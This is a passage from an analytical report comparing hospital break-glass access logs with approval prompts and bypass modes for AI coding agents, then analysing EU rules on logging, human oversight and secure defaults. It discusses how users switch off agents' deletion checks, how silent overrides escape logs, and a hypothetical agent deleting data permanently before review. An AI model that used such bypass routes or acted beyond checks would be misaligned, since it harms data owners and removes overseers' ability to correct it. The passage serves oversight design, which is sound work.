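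Heavy use of the override also makes the refusal less effective as a warning. A clinician who sees the same screen several times a day learns to clear it quickly, as developers do with approval prompts. Clinicians respond to drug alerts in a similar way. HospiMedica's *doctors issuing electronic prescriptions override most safety alerts* reports a study of 3.5 million US electronic prescriptions from 2006, which produced 233,537 alerts. Clinicians overrode more than 90% of the drug interaction warnings and 77% of the allergy warnings. Many of those decisions may have been right, since doctors often combine drugs deliberately, so a count of overrides alone cannot show how many were mistakes.

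### Using the log to change the permissions

A log may help hospitals improve the access system even if it can't be used to catch individuals. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons recorded in the log they studied pointed to ways of meeting staff's needs without an exception. They argued that more structured and detailed logging could help hospitals learn how to reduce the need for exceptions.

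If hundreds of entries a week come from doctors assessing test results for patients who have gone home, for example, the hospital could open the record automatically to whoever ordered the test. Røstad's thesis recommends this general approach, which bases access on the process of care instead of a person's department. Norwegian hospitals have since moved towards it with "decision-based" access, which opens a record because someone has decided on a treatment or an appointment. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found that checking even a few percent of exception entries at a large hospital would take a great deal of work under role-based access. It predicted that the newer model would improve matters.

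Medicine cabinets that nurses can override are a similar case. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated dispensing cabinets, reports that nurses often used the override when there was no urgency, bypassing a pharmacist's check. The causes included queues and confusion about which overrides the rules allowed. Proposed remedies included having doctors write prescriptions sooner, and recording the clinical purpose of each override so that administrators could find the faults that led nurses to use it.

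But a hospital can also shorten its exception log by giving everyone more access. Sørlandet hospital trust introduced decision-based access in 2012. According to Hystad, it granted broader permissions than it had first wanted, partly because the software did not fit everyone's work and partly because staff found frequent exceptions cumbersome. Patients may have received faster care, but a curious employee could also open some records without giving a reason, and the look-up would appear as normal access. Fewer exceptions are therefore a sign of improvement only if the hospital also checks that the new permissions go to people involved in the patient's care.

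Keeping emergency access separate from the general exception also helps. Judging by Røstad's figures, staff seem unlikely to use an emergency override for ordinary work if they have an easier way to do it. If the eight hospitals had offered only one exception, the 67 emergencies would have been hard to find among the other 54,096 entries.

### Letting software read the log

Software can search a log that is too long for people to read. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, completed in 2012, in which the hospital defined 17 suspicious patterns and tested eight of them. A program scored about 7.3 million look-ups by how far they departed from normal use. It gave 150 an especially high score, and clinic managers followed up 29.

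The pilot solved the problem of volume, since 150 entries are easy to read. Its figures do not show how many of the 29 look-ups were improper, or how many improper ones received a low score. Given how many staff admit in surveys to snooping, the program may have found only the most blatant cases. The pilot's final report nevertheless concluded that spot checks were inadequate for a hospital with so many look-ups.

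Newer procedures check the log against other records. *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (Hovind, 2025) describes how a Norwegian hospital trust compares look-ups with the employee's job history and the patient's stays. If a nurse opens the record of someone who has never been on her ward, the comparison reveals the mismatch, whatever reason she typed. It also works for normal access, so it could catch misuse after a hospital has widened its permissions. It would be much less useful for catching a nurse who opens the record of a patient on her own ward out of curiosity.

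### Breaking the glass for an AI agent

Several proposals apply break-glass access to AI agents. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a program called a broker carries out an agent's changes to a live system only if a valid certificate authorises them. If the normal checks can't run, for instance because of a network failure, the broker refuses the change. A certified human operator can then sign an emergency request. The broker verifies the signature, checks that the emergency policy allows the change, raises an alert and writes a permanent record. The agent never has the emergency credentials.

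In a hospital, a person who is refused access to a record can override the refusal herself. The broker gives that power to someone other than the agent, so the agent cannot routinely use the emergency path to finish its tasks. But if the broker often blocked useful work, operators might sign emergency requests routinely, and their log would come to resemble the Norwegian one.

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), which concerns computer systems generally, goes further. It objects to emergency accounts with permanent powers because attackers can take them over. In its design, emergency accounts can only request temporary access, which several people must approve, and each activation alerts the security team. This would suit a company that can wait a few minutes to repair a server, but a doctor with an unconscious patient may not have time to get several approvals.

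Agent systems could also improve on the typed reason. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a person approving an agent's action should see the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. For the developer whose agent requests permission to delete a directory, this would include the exact path and any web page that prompted the request. A program can record these facts itself, whereas a hospital log depends on what a hurried clinician types. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents acting in the physical world, also proposes using records of human intervention to redesign the agent's policies, much as Røstad and Edsberg suggested for hospitals.

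The hospital experience applies best to guardrails that block too much legitimate work. Like hospital staff, users of coding agents override them for everyday tasks, and an administrator who sees thousands of automatic approvals has the same difficulty as a hospital reviewer. If the log records what approved each action, she can also use it as the reviewer does, to find safe actions that deserve a narrow allow rule.

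Agents could produce many more overrides to review than clinicians do. The imagined company of 200 developers made 150,000 tool calls a day. If 17% of those used an override, the company would pass the eight hospitals' monthly total on the third day. An agent can also take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the first log entry. Reviewing a clinician's look-up the following week may still discourage her from doing it again, but a review of an agent's deletions would have to start within minutes to prevent much of the loss.

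A log that names clinicians can also deter them from misusing emergency access, because they have a legal duty of confidentiality and can lose their jobs. An agent has no job to lose and can easily write a fluent reason for every action. Its log can deter only the people responsible for the agent, such as the colleague who turned off the deletion check, and only if it names them.

Hospitals let clinicians open records immediately and review the access afterward because delay can injure a patient and opening a record leaves its contents intact. Neither reason applies to an agent trying to delete old data overnight. Waiting until morning would set the developer back a few hours, but deleting the wrong directory could destroy the data permanently. Some agents will do urgent work, including in hospitals, and may need a faster path. For most coding tasks, denying the action when in doubt is the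 better default.

Reviewers of agents have one advantage over hospital reviewers because the user's request is often on record. A hospital has to infer from job histories and ward stays whether a nurse had a reason to open a file. If the developer's organisation keeps the prompts, a program reviewing an agent's overrides could compare each deletion with what the developer asked for.

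## European rules on logs and overrides

In the European Union, the AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for commercial hardware and software. Neither set of requirements applies before December 2027. Data-protection law already restricts what an employer may record about staff who use an agent.

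### What a high-risk system must record

The AI Act divides most of its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Anthropic and OpenAI are the providers of their coding agents, and a company whose developers use those agents is a deployer.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and supervise it in use.

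Article 12 does not mention guardrails. But turning off the check on an agent's deletions can create a risk, so a log that did not record this would probably not meet the article's requirements. It is less clear how much detail the log needs, because Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database. Those contents include the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that an entry such as Claude Code's `config` is enough, even though it does not distinguish bypass mode from an ordinary allow rule.

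*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading. It points out that current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles or from the way people delegate and supervise work. On this reading, a log of a deletion would fall short of Article 12 if it didn't show whether anyone reviewed the deletion. This reading is a proposal, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

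Providers and deployers must each keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Six months may be too short to find out who changed a setting. If a colleague turned off the deletion check in a start-up script eight months before the directory disappeared, the log entry for that change could already be gone. The company would still know that the check was off if the log recorded the permission mode at the start of every run.

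Both articles depend on a log existing. If telemetry were off by default in a high-risk system, as it is in Claude Code and Codex, the provider might claim that the system "technically" allows logging, and a deployer that never turned it on might have no logs to keep. The deployer would still have to monitor the system as its instructions describe, which would be difficult without records.

### Overriding the agent and switching off the check

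The AI Act also uses "override", but to mean a person overruling the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

A developer who refuses an agent's request to delete a directory is using the power that the article protects. If she turns off approval prompts, she can no longer refuse a deletion before it happens. She might still stop the run if she is watching, but she can't reverse a permanent deletion. The article neither gives her a right to turn off the prompts nor explicitly forbids it.

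Whether a company may use an override in a high-risk system would depend partly on the system's instructions, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow them. Documenting an override can therefore limit its use as well as tell users it exists. For example, Anthropic warns users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments. This is advice for most users, but if the warning appeared in the instructions for a high-risk system, a company that ran the mode on ordinary laptops would be breaking the law.

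The remaining oversight would also have to be effective. Article 14 requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person may not have to approve every action. A supervisor who can stop the run might be enough for work that is easy to undo, but probably not for permanent deletions.

Keeping the prompts on would not guarantee effective oversight. The article requires providers to help people remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without thinking. It sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch mistakes, so it is unclear whether reviewers as careless as Anthropic's testers would satisfy it.

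A hidden override would be harder to defend in a high-risk system, since the people supervising it could not properly understand its limits. The provider must also prepare technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. An authority could check this documentation for the override, whereas NHTSA had to order Tesla to explain its setting. However, the documentation is for regulators and does not make the override public.

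EU law addresses missing guardrails more directly in one narrow area. From 2 December 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as others that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, list runtime prompt guardrails among the possible safeguards and call for providers to respond when people circumvent them. Someone who circumvents a safeguard breaks this ban only if they are trying to make the prohibited material. The ban applies whether or not a system is high-risk, but it would not affect a developer who turns off a coding agent's deletion check.

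### When the duties apply, and why most coding agents escape them

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change what Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 require.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
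| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. A system on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Coding agents change often, so a high-risk one might not keep the exemption for long.

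Most coding agents are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists the areas in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Software development is not among them. Under Annex I, a system is high-risk only if it is a product or a safety component that needs an outside safety assessment. An agent that helps write software for a medical device is normally a tool for making the device, not a component of it.

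Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose, but a provider cannot avoid that class with a line in its terms of service. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly useful, without consistent limits, will also count as intended for high-risk uses, especially if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that markets one agent for coding, office work and "anything else" is therefore more likely to fall under the high-risk rules than one that sells a tool only for editing code. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

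A deployer can also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose, and the deployer then takes on the provider's duties. A company that adapted a coding agent to screen job applicants could be in this position.

The draft guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Secure defaults and the right to stop recording

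The Cyber Resilience Act applies whether or not an AI system is classed as high-risk. It covers "products with digital elements", which include commercial software, so a coding agent that runs on a developer's machine would probably qualify. The law also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs in order to work, so it may extend to the servers that run auto mode's classifier. It excludes open-source software that its makers do not supply commercially.

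Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet its security requirements only if they are substantially modified.

Annex I contains these requirements, which manufacturers apply where relevant on the basis of a risk assessment. A product must have a secure default configuration that users can restore. Manufacturers can still offer a less secure mode, so a documented bypass mode that stays off until a user turns it on seems compatible with the rule. It is less clear whether an agent's sandbox must also be on by default, as it is in Codex but not in Claude Code. This probably depends on how well the other default checks limit the risk.

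The product must also protect its configuration from changes the user has not authorised, such as a downloaded project turning on bypass mode. Claude Code already ignores requests from projects to do this.

Another item in the annex requires the product to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to data or functions, "with an opt-out mechanism for the user". The opt-out implies that recording is on by default. The annex does not require the product to send the record anywhere, so a product with telemetry off might still comply if it keeps a local record of the relevant events.

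Opting out stops the recording but leaves the guardrail in place, so it is not itself an override in the sense used here. But if a developer opts out and then starts an unattended run in bypass mode, nobody sees the status bar, and the agent's log doesn't record the missing check. This is a silent override, and nothing in Annex I forbids it. The annex sets requirements for products, and its opt-out lets users lawfully turn off recording.

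There are good reasons to allow this. People may not want a door lock to keep a record of when they come and go, and Annex I separately requires products to process no more data than they need. The wording fits less well when a log protects people other than the user. For example, a customer who loses data because of an unchecked deletion had no say in whether the developer turned off the log.

Annex II, which lists what the instructions for users must cover, requires manufacturers to explain how to turn off automatic security updates, but not how to turn off logging. They must still describe the measures needed for secure use and foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. These requirements might lead a careful manufacturer to document the logging opt-out.

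Companies can set stricter rules for the software they use, so an employer may require its developers to leave recording on. It is less clear whether the manufacturer can let an administrator remove the developer's opt-out, because Annex I does not specify whether "the user" is the company or the individual developer. The more practical reading is that the company is the user of software that it buys and configures for work.

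When someone turns off recording, the product could write a last entry with the time and the setting that changed. This small change would keep the opt-out but show investigators where the record ends, so they would not take the lack of later entries to mean that there were no overrides. The annex arguably already calls for this entry, because turning off the log is a change to one of the product's functions.

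### Logs of staff are personal data

A log entry that contains a developer's name, or a random identifier that her employer can link to her, is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data, must tell her what it records and why, and may keep only what it needs, for only as long as it needs it. National employment law can add limits. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance.

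These limits matter because agent logs are very detailed. In the imagined company of 200 developers, each person's sessions produced 750 tool calls a day. With a time on every entry, a manager could use a log meant to explain deletions to work out when a developer started work, how long she paused and how quickly she answered prompts.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but neither that duty nor the six-month minimum covers an ordinary coding agent. An employer using such an agent therefore has no duty under the AI Act to keep staff logs, but it does have a clear legal duty to delete those it no longer needs. The GDPR does not rule out keeping logs to investigate security incidents, provided that the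 employer can justify what they contain and how long it keeps them.

An AI system that reads the logs can fall under the high-risk rules even if the coding agent does not. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that Annex III covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. A program that ranked developers by how carelessly they approved commands could therefore be high-risk. A program that looked only for signs of an attack would have a different purpose, but that difference could disappear if managers used its results in performance reviews.

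An employer can learn about overrides without watching everyone closely. It could record the action, the decision source and the permission mode for each call, and replace names with codes that only a few investigators can reverse, and only after an incident. It could leave out prompts, delete entries about harmless file reads after a few weeks, and keep entries about unchecked deletions for longer. It would lose some evidence, since a file read that seemed harmless may turn out to matter, but it would have a much stronger case that it collected only what it needed.

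### A company that turns approvals off

Suppose a European company lets its developers run a coding agent in bypass mode. They use it only for ordinary software work, and the agent's maker does not market it for any high-risk purpose. The table shows how the rules apply to this case in November 2026.

| Source | The maker | The company | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, AI literacy | Must support its own staff's understanding of AI | Must support its developers' understanding of AI | Binding now |
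| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | No duty for this use | No duty for this use | Would bind from December 2027 if the use fell under Annex III |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Must provide secure defaults and recording with an opt-out | No duty as a user | Binding from 11 December 2027, with an exemption for older products |
| GDPR and employment law | GDPR covers staff data that it receives | Both cover its logs of staff | Binding now |
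| Commission's draft guidelines | Help it classify the agent | Help it notice a change of purpose | Not binding |
| Maker's instructions | – | Advise running bypass mode in isolation | Advice, unless the agent is high-risk |

The company may therefore turn approvals off without breaking the AI Act's oversight rules. Its literacy duty is modest, because the Omnibus clarified that employers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The company could reasonably meet this duty by explaining what bypass mode switches off and which deletions still trigger a prompt.

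If the agent then deletes the directory of old data, neither the AI Act nor Annex I requires the company to show who turned off the check. But if the directory contained customers' personal data, the loss could be a personal data breach under the GDPR. The company would then have to document the facts and its response, and for that it would need the log that the AI Act did not require it to keep.

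The company would have many more duties if it also had the agent assign work to developers according to their past behaviour. Annex III covers that use, and since the maker never intended it, the company would probably become the provider as well as the deployer. From December 2027 it would have to make sure the system could log its own activity, assign a competent person who could overrule the system, and keep the logs for at least six months, subject to data-protection law. It would also have to tell its developers about the system before using it.
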